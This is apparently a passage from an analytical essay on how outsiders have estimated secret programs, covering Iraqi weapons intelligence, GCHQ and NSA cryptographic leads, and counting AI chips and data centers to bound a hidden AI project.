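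The British and American ambassadors in Moscow protested against the program in May 1990. Soviet documents that Hoffman published show that the defense minister had already objected to exchanging information with the Americans because doing so would contradict years of denials. The day after the protest, the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a highly selective account of the program. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the world. Leitenberg agrees that the military habitually lied to Gorbachev but is certain that Gorbachev knew an illegal program existed. Gorbachev had full authority over the program, but he depended on the people who ran it for details.

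### What inspectors missed in Iraq before 1991

Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, which is less than 1% in natural uranium. Iraq began a formal enrichment program in the early 1980s. In November 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), by a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, reports that they reached this judgment because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. That inference would have been sound only if the agencies had been likely to detect such a program.

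British analysts expected Iraq to need at least three years to make bomb fuel and another year to make a weapon. They assumed that Iraq would enrich uranium only with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope moves outward. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the British inquiry chaired by Lord Butler, reports that Iraq had in fact investigated four methods and made the most progress with electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets. After the 1991 Gulf War, the British concluded that Iraq could have built its first weapon by 1993.

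Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq in November 1990. The British took the visit as good evidence that Iraq had not diverted fuel from its declared reactors, and they were probably right. But inspecting those reactors could not show whether Iraq was enriching uranium at undeclared sites.

Iraq also hid biological weapons work in civilian industry. According to Davis, Iraq quickly set up a factory to make anthrax and botulinum toxin, using equipment from nominally civilian plants such as vaccine plants. American agencies thought before the war that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 liters of biological agent, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to producing more than 30,000 liters.

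Analysts resolved not to be fooled again, and some of their later estimates leaned toward overstating Iraq's weapons. For example, the British had estimated Iraq's chemical weapons stock at 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes by multiplying an annual capacity of 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes by two years. This was close to a ceiling, since it assumed that the plants had run at full capacity. Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes in the program's whole history, though inspectors could not fully verify this. After May 1991 the British stopped stating the full-capacity assumption behind their figure. The Committee of Privy Counsellors thought this created a risk that analysts would compare Iraq's declarations with the ceiling and conclude that Iraq was hiding the difference.

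### The aluminum tubes

United Nations inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Two years later, American agencies still had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. In March 2001, they learned that it was trying to buy tubes made of a very strong aluminum alloy, 7075-T6. In June, Jordan seized part of a shipment from China. Iraq kept trying other suppliers. By November it wanted 100,000 tubes, each 81 millimeters in diameter, and was paying up to $17.50 apiece.

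The CIA concluded that Iraq would use the tubes as centrifuge rotors, the parts that spin. The alloy was subject to export controls because it can be used in centrifuges. The tubes also resembled the rotors in two old centrifuge designs, one of which Iraq had worked on before 1991. Modern designs were better, but the CIA thought Iraq would build what it could without foreign help. Iraq had also demanded that the tubes differ very little from the specified dimensions, and CIA analysts thought that neither the precision nor the price made sense for a rocket. From the size of the order, they inferred a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). The CIA also consulted experienced centrifuge builders, who found the tubes more suitable for nuclear use than for anything else, according to a defense of the agency's position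 quoted in National Review.

Specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought Iraq wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. Iraq already made an 81-millimeter rocket, the Nasser 81, from tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions, and had told inspectors so in 1996. The department argued that the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for good rotors. Iraq would have had to shorten them and machine metal off the inside and outside, which would have wasted the precision it was paying for. As for the price, an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for a similar tube without the tight tolerances.

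The number of tubes also suggested that they were for rockets. According to the Robb-Silberman commission, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this poor design to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. No country secretly developing a bomb had ever operated that many. The order was ordinary for a rocket factory. Iraq had declared a stock of well over 50,000 such tubes in 1996, and its records showed that the factory had used almost twice that number since 1989.

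The CIA got important support from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, who judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. That judgment was wrong. At least fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, had made rockets from the same alloy. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. The Energy Department had published them in a report within the government in August 2001, but the analysts said they had never received it. In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied its own. The agency refused, on the grounds that it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

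### How the dissent reached policymakers

In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade. They called the aluminum tubes "compelling evidence". The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with them about the tubes. In its dissent, reproduced in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, the State Department's bureau accepted the Energy experts' technical judgment and considered it far more likely that the tubes were meant for rockets.

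Only the State Department, however, disputed the larger conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department accepted it based on other evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and reports that it had sought uranium in Niger. A reader who counted agencies would therefore have seen only one objection to that conclusion, even though the government's leading nuclear experts had rejected the main evidence for it. The Robb-Silberman commission found the Energy Department's position hard to defend because the other evidence was thin. The department's representative told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding. He also said that no one had put political pressure on the department, and the commission found no sign of such pressure on any agency's judgments about Iraqi weapons.

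The CIA told senior officials about the disagreement but made it look lopsided. One CIA paper attributed the rocket theory to "some" in the intelligence community, while describing the Army center, which disagreed with them, as the national experts. The agency also stressed that everyone agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. That was true but mattered little, because they could also be used in rockets.

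British analysts were more cautious and wrote that they had no definitive intelligence that the tubes were for a nuclear program. The British government repeated that caveat in the dossier it published in September 2002 but left out that Iraq would have had to re-engineer the tubes substantially. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that this omission materially strengthened the impression that the tubes were meant for a nuclear program.

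### How little the purchase proved

A likelihood ratio shows which probabilities the dispute depended on. Iraq had a rocket factory whether or not it was rebuilding its nuclear program, so the factory could have ordered the tubes in either case. The factory would place such an order with probability *r*, and a revived centrifuge program would do so with probability *c*. The probability of seeing an order is then *r* if Iraq was not rebuilding, and 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) if it was, assuming the two customers acted independently. The table applies this to an analyst who starts with a 30% belief that Iraq was rebuilding. The inputs are illustrative because no agency published such figures.

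| Chance the rocket factory orders (*r*) | Chance a centrifuge program orders (*c*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 16.2 | 87% |
| 80% | 80% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 80% | 20% | 1.05 | 31% |

The first row is close to the CIA's view and the third to the Energy Department's. The second combines the CIA's opinion of centrifuges with the right answer about rockets, which removes almost all of the CIA's case. When *r* is 80%, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so no argument about centrifuges could have raised the initial 30% above 35%. Yet the agencies spent months arguing about centrifuges. CIA contractors spun the tubes at up to 90,000 revolutions per minute, and the Energy Department disputed the results. The agencies could have settled the more important question, about rockets, by comparing the tubes with Iraq's 1996 declaration. The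 same limit, 1 ÷ *r*, applies to any purchase with an ordinary explanation, including many of the orders in Chinese military procurement notices.

The secrecy around the purchase did not show that the tubes were for a bomb program either. The Iraqi buyer had claimed that they were for race-car parts in Lebanon, but sanctions barred Iraq from importing the tubes for any purpose, so a buyer for the rocket factory would also have had to lie.

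The tubes' exact match with the Nasser 81 should have been strong evidence that they were for rockets, because a centrifuge designer had no technical reason to copy a rocket's dimensions. CIA and Army analysts replied that the rockets were a cover story. On that reasoning, a match with the rocket supported the nuclear theory as much as a mismatch would have, and nothing Iraq said about rockets could count against it. The Air Force had defended its missile estimate in much the same way in 1961. Jafar Diya Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment program before 1991, later pointed out that the cover would have been of little use because Iraq had difficulty importing anything at all.

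Evidence that fit only one explanation would have been more useful. A working centrifuge also needs end caps, magnetic bearings, motor parts and a vacuum casing. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion and reported in 2004, told the British inquiry that it had found no purchases of these parts and no drawings of a centrifuge with an 81-millimeter rotor. It also found that Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminum shafts 120 millimeters across, a better size for centrifuges, and was using them to help make rockets. Before the war, the agencies had reported attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, but the sources on the magnets linked them to missiles.

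The rocket explanation did not fully explain why Iraq kept seeking better tubes abroad, since it had previously made the rockets from less precise tubes and accepted lower-quality local ones in the months before the war. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this to bureaucracy and fear. The official in charge of military industry demanded quick results, and engineers who had no time to find out why the rockets were inaccurate tightened the specifications instead. This account is plausible, but an outsider could not have deduced it from a purchase order.

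### Remote collection, insiders and inspectors

Remote collection worked best for tracing goods. British intelligence followed the Chinese shipment until Jordan seized it. The British knew the alloy, specifications and quantity, but could not learn what the shipment was for. The Robb-Silberman commission found that intercepted communications were generally not useful on Iraq's nuclear program. It also found that satellite images showed construction at a suspect site around 2000 but gave little insight into the site's purpose.

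Insiders can explain what a program is for, but their value depends on whether anyone can question them and check their answers. British and American officials questioned Pasechnik in person. Almost everything the United States believed about mobile biological weapons plants in Iraq came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, whom a foreign intelligence service would not let the Americans meet. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him in under two years, but he had made the story up. Some American officials had serious doubts about him before the invasion, but nobody passed them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was preparing to present the case against Iraq to the United Nations.

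A truthful insider may also fail to persuade. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's military industry, defected in 1995 and said that Iraq had no chemical weapons left. British analysts at first thought a significant hidden stock was unlikely. But his defection also forced Iraq to admit how large its biological program had been, which made analysts more suspicious of everything Iraq said. Within a year they doubted that it had given up all its chemical weapons. Other insiders may not know the truth. According to the Iraq Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy weapons, so an honest Iraqi general could have reported a stockpile that no longer existed.

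Insider accounts can conflict even when the program was real. Davis writes that the Soviets had intercontinental missiles with plague warheads ready before 1985, while Leitenberg, who examined Soviet documents and interviewed participants, says that no one has found evidence of them. An insider's knowledge also goes out of date. Alibek left Russia in 1992, three years after Pasechnik defected, and recalls in *Biohazard* that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the program. Further defections in 1992 helped Britain and the United States establish that the program had continued after President Boris Yeltsin promised to end it. Anyone who relies on AI whistleblowers will face the same problems of limited access and outdated knowledge.

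Inspectors did best in Iraq, where they could go to a site and demand documents. In 1991 they uncovered the enrichment effort that every intelligence service had underestimated. They returned in late 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. It had traced the tubes' tight tolerances to measurements that Iraqi engineers took from a few imported rockets before 1987. The IAEA also recognized at once that documents about a uranium sale by Niger were forgeries. One dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The State Department had received the documents the previous October and soon doubted them, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks after the IAEA's report. The Committee of Privy Counsellors was surprised that British officials had not re-examined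 their intelligence as the inspectors kept finding nothing. It concluded that inspectors had been more effective in dismantling Iraq's weapons programs than anyone had realized.

Unlike Iraq, the Soviet Union had not lost a war and been forced to admit inspectors. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991, after months of negotiation, and came away more suspicious than before. Western aid later opened Biopreparat's plants and helped convert them to civilian work. In September 1992 Russia also agreed to admit visitors to its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out talks on the terms until the talks collapsed in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, when Leitenberg wrote that there was no way of knowing whether offensive work continued inside them.

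## Codebreaking agencies ahead of public research

A new way of making or breaking codes is the closest historical parallel to a secret advance in AI methods, because it may exist only in a few people's heads and some locked-up papers. Other secret programs left more physical evidence: missile bases show up in photographs, and even the Sverdlovsk laboratory caused anthrax cases. Insiders later disclosed two advances in codes from the 1970s, so we can measure how many years ahead the secret researchers were. In a third case, outsiders estimated in 2015 what an agency could probably do, and the agency has never confirmed it.

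### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In ordinary encryption, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so they must first find a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a different key that decrypts it. The best-known version, RSA, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy while recovering the primes from their product is very hard. With the tiny primes 3 and 11, the receiver might publish their product, 33, and the number 3. A sender encrypts the message 4 by cubing it to get 64, dividing by 33 and sending the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the secret number 7, but no one has publicly factored the products of over 600 digits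 that are common today.

James Ellis, at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, was the first to think of "non-secret encryption." Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* traces the idea to 1969, when a secret Bell Labs paper from the 1940s on adding and removing noise gave him the clue. If the receiver adds the noise to the line, the sender needs no secret. In January 1970 Ellis wrote that this was possible, but he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, a variant of what became RSA. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

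In 1976, the Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method much like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA in 1977. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. GCHQ then released the first of six papers its staff had written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

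The dates therefore come from GCHQ, which benefits from them. An online copy of Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999) points readers to doubts that the security researcher Ross Anderson raised about GCHQ's claim. But Diffie, who had the most credit to lose, accepted the claim. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ published two of Ellis's papers from 1970 in 2016.

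GCHQ had the idea of public-key encryption years before public researchers but got little from its head start. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see their discovery as a way to solve key distribution, and that they did not think of digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message. He attributes this to their military setting, where the problems of business and private communication did not come up. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that the technique was only then being considered for use, and that many people feared impostors would make it unworkable. Diffie and Hellman had already publicly proposed digital signatures, which address that problem.

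No outsider could have estimated this lead. The work needed no unusual equipment or buildings, and because no one had published on the subject before, there was no sudden stop in publication like the one that had alerted Flyorov.

### The unexplained tables in DES

In the second case, outsiders had access to the product of the secret knowledge for years. In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith, one of the designers, describes how it works and why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

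DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round uses eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The government published the tables but not the reasons for the numbers in them. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had advised IBM on the design, and many people suspected the tables hid a trap door, a weakness that only the agency knew how to exploit.

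The designers were in fact hiding their knowledge of an attack called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen bits. DES mixes the key into both messages identically, so this step leaves the difference between them unchanged, and the attacker can follow it without knowing the key. Only the S-boxes make the difference hard to predict, and they do so imperfectly. Coppersmith gives an example in which one input difference leads to the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would occur for only 2 pairs. An attacker who finds a likely chain of differences through the whole cipher can work back to the key.

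IBM's team knew this by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it. They allowed no output difference to occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, which limits the attacker's chance of guessing right at any one table to 1 in 4. Other rules forced the difference to pass through many tables. If a chain involves 20 tables that behave independently, its chance of success is at most 1 in 4²⁰, or about 1 in a trillion.

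Academic researchers rediscovered the attack in stages. Bert den Boer's 1988 attack on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, contained some of the ideas. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* soon showed how to break an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer, and how to break versions of up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. Their later attack on the full 16 rounds required the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

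Tables chosen at random would have been much weaker against the attack, so this result was strong evidence that the designers had known about the attack. Coppersmith confirmed this in 1994. After discussions with the NSA, he explained, the designers had kept their reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked on many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. The attacks on FEAL show that this concern was reasonable.

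Outsiders had been right that the tables contained secret knowledge but wrong about its purpose. The NSA did weaken DES, but it did so by shortening the key, whose length was public. It pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. In the late 1990s, a machine costing $250,000 could crack a 56-bit cipher, according to Bellovin's *I'm Shocked, Shocked to Find There's Cryptanalysis Going On Here* (2015).

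The rediscovery could not rule out some other weakness in DES. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* recounts that Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack since, and that Coppersmith chose to stay silent. We can infer very little from his silence, because someone bound by secrecy might do the same whether or not he had found one.

### Logjam and the cost of breaking a prime

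Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the NSA was decrypting large numbers of virtual private network (VPN) connections, but not how it did so. Companies and individuals use these encrypted links to send private traffic over the internet. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015), usually known as Logjam after one of the attacks it describes, proposed an answer by working out what an attack would cost and comparing that with the agency's leaked budget.

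The VPNs relied on the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. Both start from a public prime and a public base, say 11 and 2. One computer picks the secret number 3 and sends 2³, which is 8. The other picks 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴ after division by 11, which is 5. The first then calculates 5³ and the second 8⁴, and both divide by 11 and get a remainder of 4, which is their shared secret. The eavesdropper has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5 but needs one of the two numbers the computers picked. Finding either one means solving a discrete logarithm, which is very hard when the prime has hundreds of digits.

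The best known method has four stages. The first three take almost all the work and depend only on the prime, so an attacker can do them once and then break each connection that uses that prime with little extra work. Adrian and colleagues demonstrated this on 512-bit primes, an obsolete size that many websites still accepted. After a week of preparation for each prime, they could break a connection in about a minute.

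The most common primes were 1024 bits long, which was too large for Adrian and colleagues to attempt. They instead started from the work needed for a 768-bit prime and applied the formula for the method's running time, which gives about 1,220 times as much work for a 1024-bit prime. They published a revised estimate four years later because another team had by then solved a 768-bit case.

| Step in the estimate | 2015 | 2019 |
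|---|---|---|
| Work for a 768-bit prime | 36,500 core-years (estimated) | About 4,900 core-years (measured) |
| Work for a 1024-bit prime | About 45 million core-years | About 6 million core-years |
| Hardware to break one 1024-bit prime a year | Hundreds of millions of dollars | About $13 million |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year. The researchers converted computing time into money by pricing custom chips. In both versions, they put the first large stage, a search that divides easily among many machines, at about $8 million. In the 2015 version, the next stage was much more expensive. It would have taken Titan, then the most powerful American supercomputer, 117 years, so finishing in one year would have required about $11 billion of such machines. The researchers assumed that custom chips would cut this cost by a factor of 80, as others had estimated for a related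 problem, but they called this assumption optimistic. They warn that estimates based on the running-time formula are often off by a factor of 10, and their own estimate fell by about that much in four years.

The leaked budget allocated $10.5 billion to American codebreaking programs for 2012. The request for 2013 included $247 million for cryptanalytic computing services and $360 million for an unexplained "program C", each up by about $100 million. The NSA could have afforded the attack on these primes even at the 2015 estimate, and the 2019 figure is about an eighth of 1% of the $10.5 billion. But this gives almost no evidence about whether the NSA carried out the attack, because it would have had a large codebreaking budget either way.

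The better evidence is in the leaked descriptions of the VPN system. The system collected both sides of the opening exchange between two computers, sent them to high-performance computers and got back a key. Princeton CITP's *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (2015), by two of the paper's authors, notes that the NSA went to great lengths to collect data needed to attack Diffie-Hellman but not to break the main cipher. The two wrote that their explanation fit the known details better than any competing one, but they could not prove it.

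The NSA's target in the documents, 100,000 keys an hour, is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The researchers estimated that each 1024-bit connection would take about 30 core-days even after the preparation, so the agency would have needed 72 million ordinary cores to meet its target. It could have reduced the work with custom chips or more preparation, or recovered several keys from one calculation, but it might also have obtained many of the keys in some other way.

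### What critics disputed

Gutmann (2015), a cryptographer who replied on a mailing list, thought the NSA was more likely to have used other methods. He argued that the specific successes in the Snowden documents involved stolen keys and tampered hardware, and that an anonymous official's remark about an enormous codebreaking breakthrough could describe almost anything. He guessed that the NSA had slipped a flawed random-number generator into international standards. This is a serious rival explanation because an eavesdropper who can predict a computer's "random" secrets may also need the opening exchange, so the main clue would not distinguish the two explanations well. But a flawed generator would work only on devices that used it, while the NSA's system seemed to work on a wide range.

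A 2016 leak raised another possibility. CIO Dive reported that it included an NSA tool for extracting keys from a line of Cisco VPN devices, and that researchers had confirmed the tool worked. This is not clearly evidence against Logjam, because for many connections the NSA's system also needed a password that the two sides had shared in advance, and such a tool might have supplied that password.

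Other critics disputed how much traffic was exposed. Adrian and colleagues estimated that, because so many servers shared primes, breaking one 1024-bit prime would let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of the million most popular websites, and breaking a second would expose 66% of VPN servers and 26% of servers for secure remote login. Wouters (2015), in *66% of VPN's are not in fact broken*, replied that the VPN figure could not be measured from outside. A server may accept a weak prime in the first message and refuse it after identifying the client, and the researchers' scanner had no credentials to reach that stage. The researchers had also left out servers that rejected their offers, some of which may have done so because they required stronger primes. Only 44% of the responding servers accepted an offer, so the 66% figure amounts to about 29% of all that responded.

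Some websites matter far more to a spy than others. In a comment on Wouters's post, Eyal Ronen and Adi Shamir reported that 18.7% of the top million sites that accepted encrypted connections chose Diffie-Hellman in their test, but only 4.5% of the top 1,000 and 2% of the top 100 did. They also cited a leaked GCHQ document, probably from 2012, that put Diffie-Hellman at 5% of the encrypted web traffic the agency saw. Gutmann concluded that a machine for breaking it would have been hard to justify to a budget committee. Wouters disagreed, because VPN traffic was scarcer than web traffic but far more interesting to spies.

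Logjam showed that a large state could afford the attack and that shared primes made it worthwhile. The claim that the NSA was doing it remains a plausible inference. The paper's estimate of exposed traffic was probably too high for VPNs and measured the wrong thing for websites. Bellovin adds that specialists had known for years that 1024 bits was too few, and that the people who standardized the shared primes had understood the risk. An outsider in 2005 could have predicted most of this from public mathematics.

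### How long the leads lasted

| Advance | Known in secret | Published | Lead | Time until insiders disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 27 years |
| RSA or a close variant | November 1973 | 1977 | About 4 years | 24 years |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years | 23 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years | 20 years |
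| Breaking an ordinary 1024-bit prime | Unconfirmed, perhaps by 2013 | Not yet | At least 13 years, if real | Not disclosed |

The lead in the last row is of a different kind, because the mathematics was public and any NSA advantage came from money and hardware. As late as September 2026, the public record for factoring, a related but somewhat easier problem, was 896 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher set that record that month using the company's model Claude and idle chips.

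These figures are a poor base rate for other secret research. A lead can enter the table only after someone outside catches up and someone inside discloses the earlier work, so the longest leads may be missing. Schneier noted that it was still unknown whether the NSA had thought of public-key cryptography before the British did. Agencies also have little reason to disclose the subjects where they lagged.

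Three conditions helped the agencies stay ahead: they employed a large share of the people who worked on codes full time, they had few outside competitors, and their staff could build careers without publishing. After Diffie, Hellman and others took up the subject in the 1970s, they caught up with GCHQ within a few years. Competition did not always close the gap so quickly. Academics worked out several of the design rules of DES from its published tables, but they studied it for 13 years before they found the attack those rules were meant to stop.

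AI research today meets these conditions only in part. Its talent is concentrated, but mostly in companies rather than agencies. Far more people work publicly on AI than worked publicly on codes in 1970, although few have enough chips to test an idea at the largest scale. Companies withhold many of their methods, but they have to sell products, which customers can test. An agency still has the advantage of being able to read everything outsiders publish while keeping its own work secret.

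A lead as long as GCHQ's would matter more in AI than it did in cryptography. If the computing needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a group four years ahead on methods could match public systems with 1/64 as many chips. But while Cocks could check his method on paper, an AI developer has to train models to test a new method, and large training runs use chips and electricity that outsiders can look for. A long secret lead is therefore more plausible in a narrow task, such as breaking one kind of cipher, than in general AI.

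AI companies may now hold the secret lead in codebreaking. *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* (The Information, October 2026) reported that leading cryptographers were worried after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper, though not on keys of 2048 bits or more (Kovacs 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

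Later that month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had unpublished results relevant to codebreaking. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that this grew into a rumor that one of them could factor large numbers easily. Aaronson cited several reliable sources, but America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) notes that he had not seen the work himself and that he expected the result he knew about to pose no imminent danger to systems in use. A company with a fast factoring method could prove it without revealing how the method works by publishing the factors of a large RSA number, which anyone could check by multiplying them together. An agency that wanted to keep reading other people's messages would have reason to keep such a method secret.

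## Counting AI chips and data centers to bound a hidden project

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a handful of companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Because there are so few suppliers, outsiders can estimate the maximum size of a hidden AI project by estimating how many chips the industry has sold and subtracting those with known owners. They can also search for the buildings that house the chips, which need a lot of electricity and cooling.

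Most of the public data for counting AI chips and data centers comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. The data suggest that about a million H100-equivalents had no identifiable owner at the end of 2025, and satellite images can probably reveal an undisguised site with 10,000 or more. Neither figure bounds what a government could do secretly with chips in a publicly known data center.

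### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten started from Epoch's estimate that manufacturers had produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch attributes 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it assigns 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixed category of other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million untraced. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

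They call the units chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is smaller. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so about 435,000 TPUv7s would make up the missing million.

The step from 4.5 million to one million is a reasonable judgment rather than a calculation. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the most important other owners are probably dozens of smaller cloud companies. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data centers and probably owned more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Elon Musk's xAI, which had over half a million H100-equivalents. The category also includes businesses that buy their own chips, projects that foreign governments support, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. A secret government purchase could easily be hidden among these ordinary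 purchases.

The remainder is also small compared with the errors in the estimates behind it. A million is 5% of 20.2 million, while most of Epoch's sales estimates have a 90% range of about 1.5 times in either direction. Epoch estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the company's revenue by the likely price of each chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales compares the results with figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for sales outside China through October 2025. For Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation, Epoch estimated 2.54 million chips and Huang gave 3 million. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Epoch estimated 4.3 million and Huang gave 4 million. A Blackwell chip equals a little over two H100s, so the net difference is roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents, or three-quarters of the supposed remainder. The method is accurate enough to count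 chips in the millions, but too coarse to detect a remainder of one million.

No one has traced the other 15.7 million chips to their owners either. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership explains that Nvidia discloses roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. Epoch divides that share among them using analysts' estimates, which attribute about 21% of the revenue to Microsoft, and checks the results against each company's capital spending. An error of one percentage point in a company's share of the world total would assign about 200,000 H100-equivalents to the wrong owner. If analysts had mistaken a secret buyer's orders for Microsoft's, those chips would be counted among the 15.7 million attributed to known owners, and the subtraction would miss them.

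Timing creates an even larger gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 12 to 16 million were running, because companies take three to six months to install new chips. The other 4 to 8 million were with server assemblers, in transit or in unfinished buildings. Sales figures can't show whether a chip missing from every known data center is hidden or not yet installed.

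These totals describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the total would reach 67 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year, which would give a total of about 54 million. If 5% still has no identifiable owner, the unexplained remainder is now about 3 million, three times Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, so their limit gets looser as the stock grows even if no one is hiding anything.

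### Sizing a data center from its fans

Epoch's other count starts with buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database, researchers get most of their leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then look for the site in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images for freshly cleared land there and found buildings that matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

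Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. American data centers normally need a local air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application may list the number and power of the generators, the planned buildings, and the owner.

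Cooling equipment is the best visible clue to how much computing a data center holds, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, floor area, and the number and size of its fans. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, Epoch's model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies 211.7 megawatts at the industry's standard rates of 3 gallons a minute and 4,396 watts per "ton" of cooling.

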